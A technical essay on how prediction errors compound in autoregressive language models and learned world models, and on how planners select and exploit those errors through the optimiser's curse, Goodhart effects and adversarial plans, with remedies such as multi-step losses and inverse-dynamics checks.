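If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong (e = 1%), a 500-token answer is correct only 0.7% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, as stated on a slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In a thread reproduced on a Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs inevitably err"), LeCun added that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem.

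The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he still saw the language-model approach as essentially a dead end and favoured world models. But the formula applies just as well to a world model that runs on its own predictions, such as DINO-WM, which LeCun co-authored and whose growing errors Alrasheed and colleagues measured.

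The repair assumption is the weakest of the three. One commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. Miranda suggests a simple alternative to LeCun's formula, in which the text can leave the track and return to it. Suppose it leaves with probability 0.01 at each step and returns with probability 0.2. The probability of being on track then levels off at about 95% as the text gets longer. The chance that it never leaves the track over n steps still falls as 0.99ⁿ, but the final answer can be correct even if earlier steps were wrong. Miranda proposes testing which formula fits models that work with a proof checker, since a checker lets them discard a bad step and try again.

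Another commenter in the same thread defends LeCun's conclusion without the independence assumption, arguing that even small differences between the model's next-token probabilities and those of human writing add up. If the average log-ratio between them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token text from the model is typically about 22,000 times less probable as human writing than as model output. The model is then continuing a kind of text that is rare in its training data. The reply is that almost any long text is individually improbable, and what matters is whether each next step makes sense given the text so far.

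I find the reply right about probability, but the worry about unfamiliar text can be tested, and it has some truth in it.

 It predicts that a model will do worse after its own mistakes than after correct text.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned common words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

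A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline came from new mistakes and not from old ones carried forward. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but they also got worse after a faulty one. In the recursion, this means that ε rises as errors accumulate.

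Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards completing the task rather than predicting likely text, and the models' reasoning at each turn did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

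In a separate test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were independent and permanent, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 additions. The paper also stresses that, under the formula, halving e when it is already small doubles the length of task a model can complete.

A language model's mistakes can be checked against its earlier text, an advantage that video models mostly lack. When a sum is wrong, for example, the numbers that contradict it are still in the text. But when a video model wrongly predicts that a robot has grasped a piece of fruit, the next frames show the fruit in the gripper, with no sign that the real gripper missed.

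### Training on the model's own predictions

Teacher forcing gives a model only recorded inputs during training, so an obvious remedy is to feed it some of its own outputs as well. Samy Bengio and colleagues at Google proposed a way to do this in 2015, called scheduled sampling. At each position in a training sequence, the software randomly picks either the recorded item or the model's own prediction as the next input. It picks mostly recorded items at first, then more predictions as training continues. The target is always the next recorded item.

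Scheduled sampling can teach a model the wrong probabilities when outcomes involve chance. Suppose a cup slips from the gripper at the first step half the time, and afterwards a held cup stays held and a dropped cup stays on the floor. The model correctly samples "held" or "dropped" with equal probability, but its sample is independent of what happened in the recording. If training always uses the model's sample as the second input, half of the "dropped" inputs come with the target "held". The model then learns that a cup on the floor has a 50% chance of being back in the gripper one step later. Ferenc Huszár pointed out in 2015 that scheduled sampling need not lead to the true probabilities, even with unlimited data.

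Data as Demonstrator, which Arun Venkatraman, Martial Hebert and Andrew Bagnell published the same year, adapts DAgger to prediction by using the recording as the expert. Engineers train a model on the recording, then run it on its own outputs along each recorded action sequence. They pair each predicted state with the true state from one step later, add these pairs to the data and retrain, usually several times. If the model places the cup a centimetre too far to the left in one prediction, the new pair trains it to correct that error in the next.

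Each round requires a full set of rollouts and more training, and can add as many pairs as the original log contained. The labels also make sense only while the prediction is close to the recording. If the model predicts a miss where the real gripper caught the cup, the new pair has an empty gripper as its input and a gripper holding the cup as its target. Training on that pair teaches the model that cups can jump into the gripper, which is the kind of error a planner could exploit.

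Erik Talvitie studied a similar method for models too simple to represent their environment exactly. In a 2017 paper on self-correcting models, he proved that error on the model's own predicted states is more closely tied to planning performance than ordinary one-step error. The algorithm with guarantees applies to deterministic environments, where the slipping-cup problem doesn't arise. The real and imagined rollouts must also use the same actions, since otherwise the recorded next state is the wrong training target.

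Reinforcement learning partly addresses the same problem in language models. Sinha and colleagues recount that researchers proposed it in 2015 to address exposure bias, the mismatch between training on true inputs and running on the model's own outputs. The model writes a whole answer and receives a reward for the result, so training doesn't need a recorded next word that still fits after the model makes a mistake. This requires a way to score the answer.

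### Losses over several steps

A multi-step loss starts from a true state, runs the model for K steps on its own outputs and adds up the errors:

loss = ‖ŝ₁ − s₁‖² + ‖ŝ₂ − s₂‖² + … + ‖ŝ_K − s_K‖²

Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the whole sum, taking into account how each prediction affects the later ones. V-JEPA 2 includes a two-step version. Suppose two models each misplace a cup by one centimetre per step, and these errors add up. One always errs to the left, and the other alternates between left and right. Their one-step losses are identical. After ten steps, however, the first model is ten centimetres off and the second is exactly right, and the second model's ten-step loss is much lower.

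Computation and memory grow with K. The training signal also passes through the model once for every step, so its size can change by a factor of up to Lᴷ. Over fifty steps, that factor is about 117 when L is 1.1, which can make training unstable. When L is 0.9, it is about 0.005, so the late errors hardly influence the early predictions. Chance outcomes are again a problem, because the single prediction with the lowest squared error may be an outcome that never happens. If a dropped cup rolls ten centimetres left or right with equal probability, that prediction puts the cup in the middle.

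Another approach avoids feeding predictions back into the model. In 2019, Asadi and colleagues proposed training a model to take a state and a sequence of K actions and directly predict the state after the last action. Errors don't compound within those K steps, but the model has to learn from far more varied inputs. Even two possible actions give 1,024 different sequences of ten. Longer jumps can also reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the number of frames their model generated at once, from 124 to 243, its average score fell from 51.59 to 49.07.

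### Noise in the context

Training with noise also prepares a model for imperfect inputs and takes less computation. Engineers add random disturbances to the true past states but keep the true next state as the target. The model learns to move slightly wrong inputs back towards familiar states, which lowers L near the training data. GameNGen, a 2024 Google model that generates the game Doom frame by frame, uses this method. Without the noise, its picture deteriorated within a few dozen frames even when the player stood still.

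The added noise makes predictions less precise. Suppose real cup positions vary around their average with a standard deviation of five millimetres, and the noise has the same standard deviation. The model's best guess is then half the observed deviation, so it treats a cup that is six millimetres off-centre as three millimetres off. At the rim, that error can make a grasp miss. GameNGen's developers reduce this loss of precision by also giving the model the noise level, so that it can rely more on clean inputs.

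Random noise also doesn't resemble many of the errors that models make. It may blur a piece of fruit or shift it slightly, but it won't move the fruit from the table into the gripper. Alrasheed and colleagues' results suggest how much this matters. They trained a separate network to remove random noise from real states and used it to correct a world model's predictions. Applying it at every step reduced the error by 8.2% at the first step and by 3.5% at the ninth. A single correction at the start had no lasting effect. The network could pull an implausible state back towards plausible ones, but it couldn't detect an error when the model had predicted a plausible state that wasn't the one that occurred.

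Wang and colleagues' video generator starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. Motion and layout take shape in the early, noisiest stages, and fine detail comes later. They concentrated training on the noisy stages and left the context unaltered. This raised the average validation score from 52.69 to 61.15, with gains of about 12 points on each of the long tracks, without adding parameters. This training reduces the error in what each chunk depicts, though Dianjing's scores still fall substantially on long episodes.

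### Losses aimed at value

All of these methods try to predict the state accurately, but a planner needs only the parts that affect reward. Value-aware losses measure error by its effect on V(s), the expected return from state s:

loss = (Σ P̂(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′))²

The sums run over all possible next states. Predicting the wrong pattern on the tablecloth adds nothing to the loss. If holding the cup has a value of 1 and missing it a value of 0.2, a model that predicts a 95% chance of a grasp instead of the true 5% gets the expected value wrong by 0.72, which squares to a loss of about 0.52. MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, uses a related idea. Its model learns to predict rewards, values and good moves over several steps, without having to reproduce the board or the screen.

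The drawback is that V is an estimate tied to a particular policy and reward. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 and a state worth 0. A model that always predicts some third state worth 0.5 has zero loss, even if that state could never follow. If the policy later learns to recover from the bad state, raising that state's value from 0 to 0.6, the action's true value rises to 0.8. The model's prediction stays at 0.5 unless the third state's value also rises. A model trained to predict states could be reused with the new values, but this one needs retraining, as it would for a task with a different reward.

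## Why optimisation selects the errors that favour a plan

A world model can be right about plans on average and still mislead a planner. Suppose it overrates some plans and underrates others by similar amounts. Over a large random sample these errors cancel, so an engineer who checks random plans finds no bias. But a planner executes the plan with the highest estimate, and overrated plans are more likely to rank highest.

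### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options, such as ways to develop an oil field, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased (its average error is zero), the chosen option will on average turn out worse than estimated.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then V_c is at least V_b, and μ_c is at most μ_b, so

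V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b

The right side averages zero because b is the same option however the estimates turn out. The left side is the disappointment, so its average can't be negative, and that average is positive whenever errors can change the choice.

If three options are all truly worth 0 and the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but slowly. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is still 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction put right.)

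### Choosing among a hundred plans

A planner might compare 100 plans whose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model adds an independent Gaussian error to each value, which is small for a short rollout and larger for a long one.

| | Short rollout | Long rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Predicted value of the chosen plan | 1.28 | 1.77 |
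| True value of the chosen plan | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| True value of the best plan available | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The highest of 100 Gaussian draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. For the long rollout, the predicted values have a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and so a standard deviation of 0.71, which puts the top plan's predicted value 1.77 above the mean on average. Half of the variance comes from errors, so on average half of that lead does too. For the short rollout, errors account for only 4% of the variance. The plan chosen with the long rollout therefore has, on average, a higher predicted value but a lower true value than the plan chosen with the short one.

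Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how much plans differ. In this example, this halves every long-rollout estimate. The disappointment disappears, but the planner still picks the same plan because the estimates stay in the same order.

The correction changes the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted value of 1.0 with an error standard deviation of 0.1, while an unfamiliar plan has a predicted value of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The corrected values are 0.96 and 0.75, so the familiar plan is the better choice. Without the correction, a planner tends to favour the plans whose values the model predicts least reliably. If 50 of the 100 plans are familiar and 50 unfamiliar, and both groups are equally good, the plan with the highest predicted value is an unfamiliar one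 about 87% of the time.

Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. For a world model, that means knowing how large its errors are for each plan, including plans unlike anything in its training data.

### Errors that plans share

An error that raises every estimate by the same amount doesn't affect the choice of plan. More generally, if the errors of any two plans have correlation ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ of the error variance can change which of the two ranks higher. With ρ = 0.75 in the long-rollout example, the true value of the chosen plan rises from 0.89 to 1.12, although each estimate is as inaccurate as before.

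Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, ran saved sets of 128 candidate plans in a simulator and compared the outcomes with the models' predictions. Before any further training, between 35% and 83% of the variance in the models' errors about distance to the goal was shared by all candidates in a given situation, so it did not affect their ranking. Further training reduced prediction error by 23% in both a block-pushing task and a cube-moving task. It closed 57% of the gap between the planner's choices and those it would have made with the true outcomes in the pushing task, but only 8% in the cube task, which was indistinguishable from no improvement. Most of the error removed in the cube task had never affected the ranking.

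Correlation between plans' errors doesn't always help. If a model wrongly predicts that closing the gripper two centimetres early still catches the cup, it overrates every hasty plan. That shared error doesn't affect the choice between two hasty plans, but it can put all of them above the careful ones. Checking slight variations of the winning plan won't expose the mistake, since the model overrates those too.

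### Longer horizons add both errors and plans

A planner that chooses among b actions at each of T steps has bᵀ possible plans. Suppose all of them are equally good, and the model adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to the value of each step in each plan. Errors of opposite sign partly cancel, so a typical plan's total error is about σ√T.

For large N, the largest of N independent Gaussian errors is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero. Here N is bᵀ, so ln N is T ln b, and the error of the best-looking plan is about

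σ√T × √(2T ln b) = σT√(2 ln b)

One factor of √T comes from adding up more errors and the other from choosing among more plans. With ten actions per step and σ = 0.01, the two errors grow as follows.

| Steps | Typical plan | Best-looking plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.15 |

At 100 steps, the winner's error is more than twenty times the error an engineer would find by testing random plans. The formula is a first-order approximation, which is too high for small numbers of plans. (For 100 plans it gives 3.03 standard deviations instead of 2.51.)

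The errors of different plans aren't independent, since two plans that begin with the same thirty actions share the errors of those thirty steps. The plans' total errors form a branching random walk, whose maximum has the same leading term as if they were independent, σT√(2 ln b). There are far fewer distinct errors when many action sequences lead to the same few states. But a plan may then be able to return repeatedly to the most overrated step, in which case its error still grows in proportion to T.

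The derivation also assumes a planner that finds the best of all bᵀ plans. Dynamic programming can do this in small problems, but a robot's planner samples far fewer plans. V-JEPA 2's planner scored 8,000 candidates for each action. If those were independent draws, the winning plan's error would be roughly four times the typical error at any horizon, and would grow only as √T. A weak search thus gives some accidental protection against selecting large errors, and a better search algorithm removes it.

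In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a related bound for N candidates whose real costs may differ. On average, the chosen plan's real cost exceeds the lowest among the candidates by at most 2σ√(2 ln N), where σ is now the size of a whole plan's error. The proof assumes that the errors average zero, have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and are independent of the plans' real costs, and that the candidates are fixed in advance. The cross-entropy method violates the last assumption because it draws new candidates near the ones that scored well. If those scored well because of errors, the next round searches more thoroughly among plans with similar errors.

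### Plans unlike the training data

The errors so far have been random noise, but optimisation can also lead to places where a model is consistently wrong. Suppose the value of closing the gripper at speed v, as a fraction of its top speed, is v − v³, because closing faster helps until the fingers start to knock the cup away. The recorded data only covers speeds up to 0.3, where the straight line v fits to within 0.027. The planner follows the line to v = 1, where the predicted value is 1 and the true value is 0. The best speed was 0.58, with a value of 0.38, and even the slowest recorded attempts had values above 0. If the model can only represent straight lines, more data from speeds below 0.3 would not stop the planner from choosing v = 1.

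Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide to a goal once people optimise it. For a world model, the measure is the imagined return and the goal is the real return. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies such failures.

They call the optimiser's curse *regressional* Goodhart, which is unavoidable whenever the measure is inexact. The gripper's speed is *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the system out of the region where the measure tracked the goal. This can happen because the fitted relationship was too simple, as here, or because the world changes abruptly beyond some point, as when a cup that slides under a gentle push tips over under a harder one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that Bayesian reasoning can deal with the regressional kind, but that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes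 sharply.

In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. Suppose operators closed the gripper only after they saw the cup between its fingers. In the log, closing the gripper then strongly predicts a successful grasp. A model that learns this correlation, but not that the cup has to be there first, will predict success whenever the planner closes the gripper.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, such as a person who games a performance target. A robot's planner can exploit its model without such an opponent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* distinguishes exploitation by the optimiser itself from exploitation by outside adversaries.

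### Searching with gradients

An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier gave a 99% probability that it showed a tabby cat. They argue that planning in a world model is the same kind of search, with actions in place of pixels and predicted cost in place of the classifier's score.

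Such a search often uses gradients, which show how the score would change if each input number moved slightly. A fifty-step plan for an arm with seven numbers per action contains 350 numbers. Suppose a small change to any one of them can raise or lower the model's error by 0.001, depending on its direction. Changing all of them in random directions typically shifts the error by 0.001 × √350, or about 0.02. A search that follows the gradient can change every number in the direction that raises the predicted value, which shifts the error by 0.35 without any single action having to look unusual. As with the horizon, the total of random errors grows with the square root of their number, while the total of selected errors grows in proportion to it.

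This is a worst case, because real planners follow the gradient of the whole predicted value, which includes true improvements as well as errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared a gradient-based planner with planners that draw random samples. On average, predicted returns exceeded the returns received by 2.05 to 2.19 for ten-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for thirty-step plans. The plain gradient planner overestimated returns the most at the longer horizons, but a version combined with sampling overestimated them no more than sampling alone. All the planners shared much of this gap, because the value estimate at the end of each plan was deliberately biased towards favourable outcomes.

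Sampling planners can also find adversarial plans. Tian and colleagues ran thirteen tests with sampling planners. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved.

### When more search helps

With Gaussian errors that are independent of the true values, more search keeps improving the result. If the planner in the long-rollout example compares 10,000 plans instead of 100, the chosen plan's true value rises from 0.89 to 1.36, although the disappointment rises by the same amount.

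Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the effect of optimisation on true value depends on the tails of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In one of their models, each option has a true value V and a measurement error X, and the optimiser accepts any option whose measured value, V + X, is above a threshold. They prove that if X is independent of V and has light enough tails, the average V of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided V itself has no upper limit. If X has sufficiently heavier tails than V, the average V falls back to that of an option picked at random.

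For example, suppose one plan in ten really lifts the cup and is worth 1, while the others are worth 0. The table gives the share of accepted plans that lift the cup. In the Gaussian column, errors have a standard deviation of 1. In the heavy-tailed column, an error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1.

| Threshold | Gaussian errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 44% | 31% |
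| 3 | 65% | 20% |
| 5 | 92% | 15% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 12% |

A good plan needs an error of 4 to pass a threshold of 5, while a bad plan needs an error of 5. If errors are Gaussian, an error above 4 is about 110 times as likely as one above 5, so nearly all the accepted plans are good. If errors are heavy-tailed, it is only 1.6 times as likely, so whether a plan is good has little effect on whether it is accepted. Moderate selection raised the success rate from 10% to 31%, but stricter selection lost most of that gain.

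El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful (*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes optimisation going from useless to harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

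Engineers often try to keep a new policy close to an old one by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, but this doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. Suppose the old policy produces a plan with an imagined return above 10,000 once in a hundred million attempts, and the new policy does so once in a thousand but is otherwise the same. The average imagined return rises by at least 10, while the divergence is only about 0.01. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, the imagined gain can be as large as one likes while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

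Choosing the best of n random samples is safer in this respect, because a few hundred samples will almost never include a one-in-a-hundred-million plan. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this method avoids the severe form of the failure for a class of moderately heavy tails. That class excludes power laws like the one in the table.

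In the cup task, the reward is never more than 1, so the errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but they can still favour a bad plan. If the model wrongly predicts that a plan is certain to grasp the cup, that plan scores 1, and no plan whose reward is predicted accurately can score higher.

The assumption that errors are independent of true values is also doubtful. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the model scores very good and very bad plans correctly but makes large, unbiased Gaussian errors on mediocre ones. Almost all the highest scores then go to mediocre plans, so extreme selection brings the true value back to average even though the errors have light tails. They suspect that such a dependence explains why optimising a learned reward model too hard lowers real quality, since the reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. In a world model, the dependence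 can be worse and push the true value below that of a random plan, because skipping a difficult step may make a plan both overrated and bad.

Jia and colleagues tested selection on its own by giving a model 30 recorded action sequences for each of 168 simulated manipulation tasks. In 95% of the tasks, at least one sequence worked. DINO-WM's choice succeeded in 50%, compared with 45% for a random pick. When the researchers scored the real outcomes with the same cost function, the choice succeeded in 80%, so most of the loss came from the predictions. Where the model ranked the sequences best, offering it more of them raised success from 47% to 63%. Where it ranked them worst, more choice lowered success from 42% to 32%. (Part of that contrast is automatic, because the researchers grouped the tasks by how well the model had ranked these same sequences.)

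### Planner overfitting

If longer horizons give an optimiser more errors to select from, a planner may do better with a shorter horizon than the task requires. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that this happens in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* and compared it to overfitting, in which a flexible model fits the noise in a small dataset.

They distinguish two discount factors. One defines the task and stays fixed, and the other is a planner setting. With a planning discount of 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, barring ties. As the planning discount rises, more policies can be optimal for some transition probabilities, so the planner in effect searches a larger set of policies. For ten states and two actions, the size of this set grows from 1 to at least 256.

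Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the planner's loss with two parts. One part is the cost of ignoring later rewards, which shrinks as the planning discount approaches the true one. The other comes from errors in the model, and is proportional to

1/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(k|Π|)/n)

Here γ is the planning discount, n is the number of samples of each action in each state, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal, and k doesn't depend on the horizon. The square root of a logarithm appears for much the same reason as in the optimiser's curse, because the proof has to allow for the largest error among all the policies the planner might choose. This part grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data, so an intermediate horizon is usually best, and the best horizon lengthens as data accumulate.

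They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. The true discount was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. They built models from 5 to 50 short recordings of random behaviour and found the exact best policy in each model. The best planning discount averaged less than 0.65, a horizon of under three steps, and rose with the amount of data.

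These horizons are short partly because the environments have random transitions, which soon erase the effect of any one action, so a planner loses little by ignoring the distant future. But a robot arm that needs twelve steps to reach a cup can't plan the grasp with a three-step search unless it has another way to identify promising positions, such as an estimate of later value.

The same pattern appeared when the simulator was exact. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, an algorithm that builds a search tree by sampling possible futures from the current state, on RockSample, a standard planning problem. Each tree used a limited number of samples. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. A planner can therefore overfit to random variation in its own samples, even without a learned model.

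## Planners that search the model before acting

Planners like V-JEPA 2's search the model for a good sequence of actions, execute the first few, observe the result and search again. Control engineers call this cycle model predictive control. The search can choose a sequence because the model wrongly predicts a good outcome for it, and the two common search methods encounter such errors in different ways.

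### Sampling sequences and following gradients

The cross-entropy method maintains a Gaussian distribution over action sequences. In the version that Tian and colleagues tested, each round draws 300 sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and refits the distribution's mean and spread to them. After 30 rounds the planner returns the mean as its plan. A related method, MPPI (model predictive path integral control), averages all the sequences, giving exponentially more weight to those with a lower predicted cost. Both methods need only the model's outputs. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that minimising the predicted cost does nothing to keep the search near the actions in the training data.

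Gradient-based planning starts from one random sequence and improves it step by step. Write a for the whole sequence, ŝ(a) for the predicted end state, g for the goal and η for a small step size. The planner repeats

a ← a − η∇ₐ‖ŝ(a) − g‖²

This method is much faster because each step needs one rollout instead of 300. Its weakness is that it relies on the slope of the model's predictions with respect to the actions. Ordinary training compares predicted states with recorded ones and doesn't check those slopes.

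*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measures a "model-simulator gap", the real distance from the goal after a plan minus the distance the model predicted. On 50 maze problems in PointMaze, the gap grew as the gradient search went on, while the cross-entropy method had almost no gap. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a gap of this kind, measured at the plan the planner chooses, limits how far that plan can fall short of the best one. Average prediction error on the training data does not limit this shortfall.

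### Plans that get worse as the search goes on

The PointMaze result made sampling look safe. Tian and colleagues tested this on their Wall task, in which an agent has to pass through a door into a second room. They ran the cross-entropy planner with DINO-WM and executed its current plan after every round, each time from the same starting position. Over 148 problems, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, but the real cost rose after round 11.

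They call a plan "adversarial" if it succeeds in the model's prediction but misses the goal when the agent carries it out. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems its final plan fails, among those that its plan from at least one round solves. On Wall, the cross-entropy method solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plans failed 64 of them, a rate of 52%.

They repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, all in simulation. Like DINO-WM, the released models LeWM and JEPA-WM predict image features instead of pixels. The tasks include moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube), pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) and bending a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). The last column gives success with the round-trip check, a repair described below.

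| Model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success | Success with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |
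| LeWM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 100% | 92% |

(For MPPI, the rate describes the averaged plan, while the success figures describe a sampled one.)

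As the last row shows, PointMaze is one of only two combinations in which the cross-entropy method lost none of its solved problems, which explains the earlier good result. With the same kind of model, it lost half of its solved problems on Wall.

The adversarial rate can overstate the harm from longer search. With thirty plans per problem, a planner has thirty chances to reach the goal, sometimes by luck, and its rate would be positive even if its plans merely fluctuated. On Wall, the planner solved 82% of the problems in at least one round, but no more than 56% in any single round. The drop from 56% to 39% is therefore better evidence that longer search does harm. On Cube, the corresponding drop was only from 68% to 64%.

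DINO-WM's failures on Wall also come from a specific error in the training data. The images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record a move of only one. The model learned both, so the position it predicts moves only half as far as the agent does. The search exploited this error with actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and success rose to 82%. The model's validation loss had looked normal throughout.

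### Why the model's predictions don't expose bad plans

One defence is to check a plan for warning signs before executing it. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems that an earlier round had solved, using various scores to try to distinguish later plans that still worked from those that had become adversarial. They measured each score by the probability that it ranks a random adversarial plan as more suspicious than a random working one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

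The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty measures scored 0.56 and 0.63. These results are poor because the search keeps only plans whose predicted ending looks like the goal, which is an ordinary image from the task. When the search ends, good and bad plans have almost the same predicted ending, so a score computed from that ending barely separates them.

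The actions themselves are slightly more informative. On Wall, the share of actions outside the range of the training data scored 0.63, and clipping every action to that range lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where only 3% of actions were out of range, clipping left the rate at 16% and slightly lowered success. The adversarial plans on Cube combine ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicts incorrectly.

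### Reading the actions back

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan includes the actions that are supposed to have produced the prediction. In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026), from the South Korean universities POSTECH and KAIST, use these actions to check each step of a plan. They train a second network, an inverse dynamics model, to infer the action between two consecutive states. If the inferred action differs from the planned one, the mismatch adds to the plan's cost.

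In the cup task, suppose a plan closes the gripper two centimetres short of the cup, but the world model predicts that the gripper now holds it. The inverse model, trained on real steps, compares the states before and after and infers that the hand moved forward. The plan contains no such movement, so the planner penalizes it. The ordinary objective would not penalize this mismatch because it depends only on the end state.

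According to Sina's Chinese-language article *POSTECH与KAIST联手解决AI规划中的幻觉问题* (2026), the method raised success rates by 4 to 14 percentage points on three tasks with two world models. In a rope-shaping task, it cut the average distance between the final and intended shapes from 1.38 to 0.56.

Tian and colleagues changed what the inverse model has to infer. Their world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same place. Moves of 1 and 3 centimetres end where two moves of 2 centimetres do, so the states at either end determine only the total. On TwoRoom, an inverse network explained 96% of the variation in the totals, but predicted the individual actions no better than guessing their average. The round-trip check therefore compares totals. With r for the average squared mismatch over a plan and c for its predicted cost, the planner minimises

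c + β(σ_c/σ_r)r

Here σ_c and σ_r are the standard deviations of the two terms among the current candidates. Dividing one by the other keeps the check's influence on the ranking steady when the terms have very different sizes. The weight β is the only setting to tune.

The check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time. Checking individual actions, as ACID does, gave 64% success. To see what had changed, the researchers executed 50 candidates from a single round. Without the check, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. With the check, the figure at round 20 was 80%.

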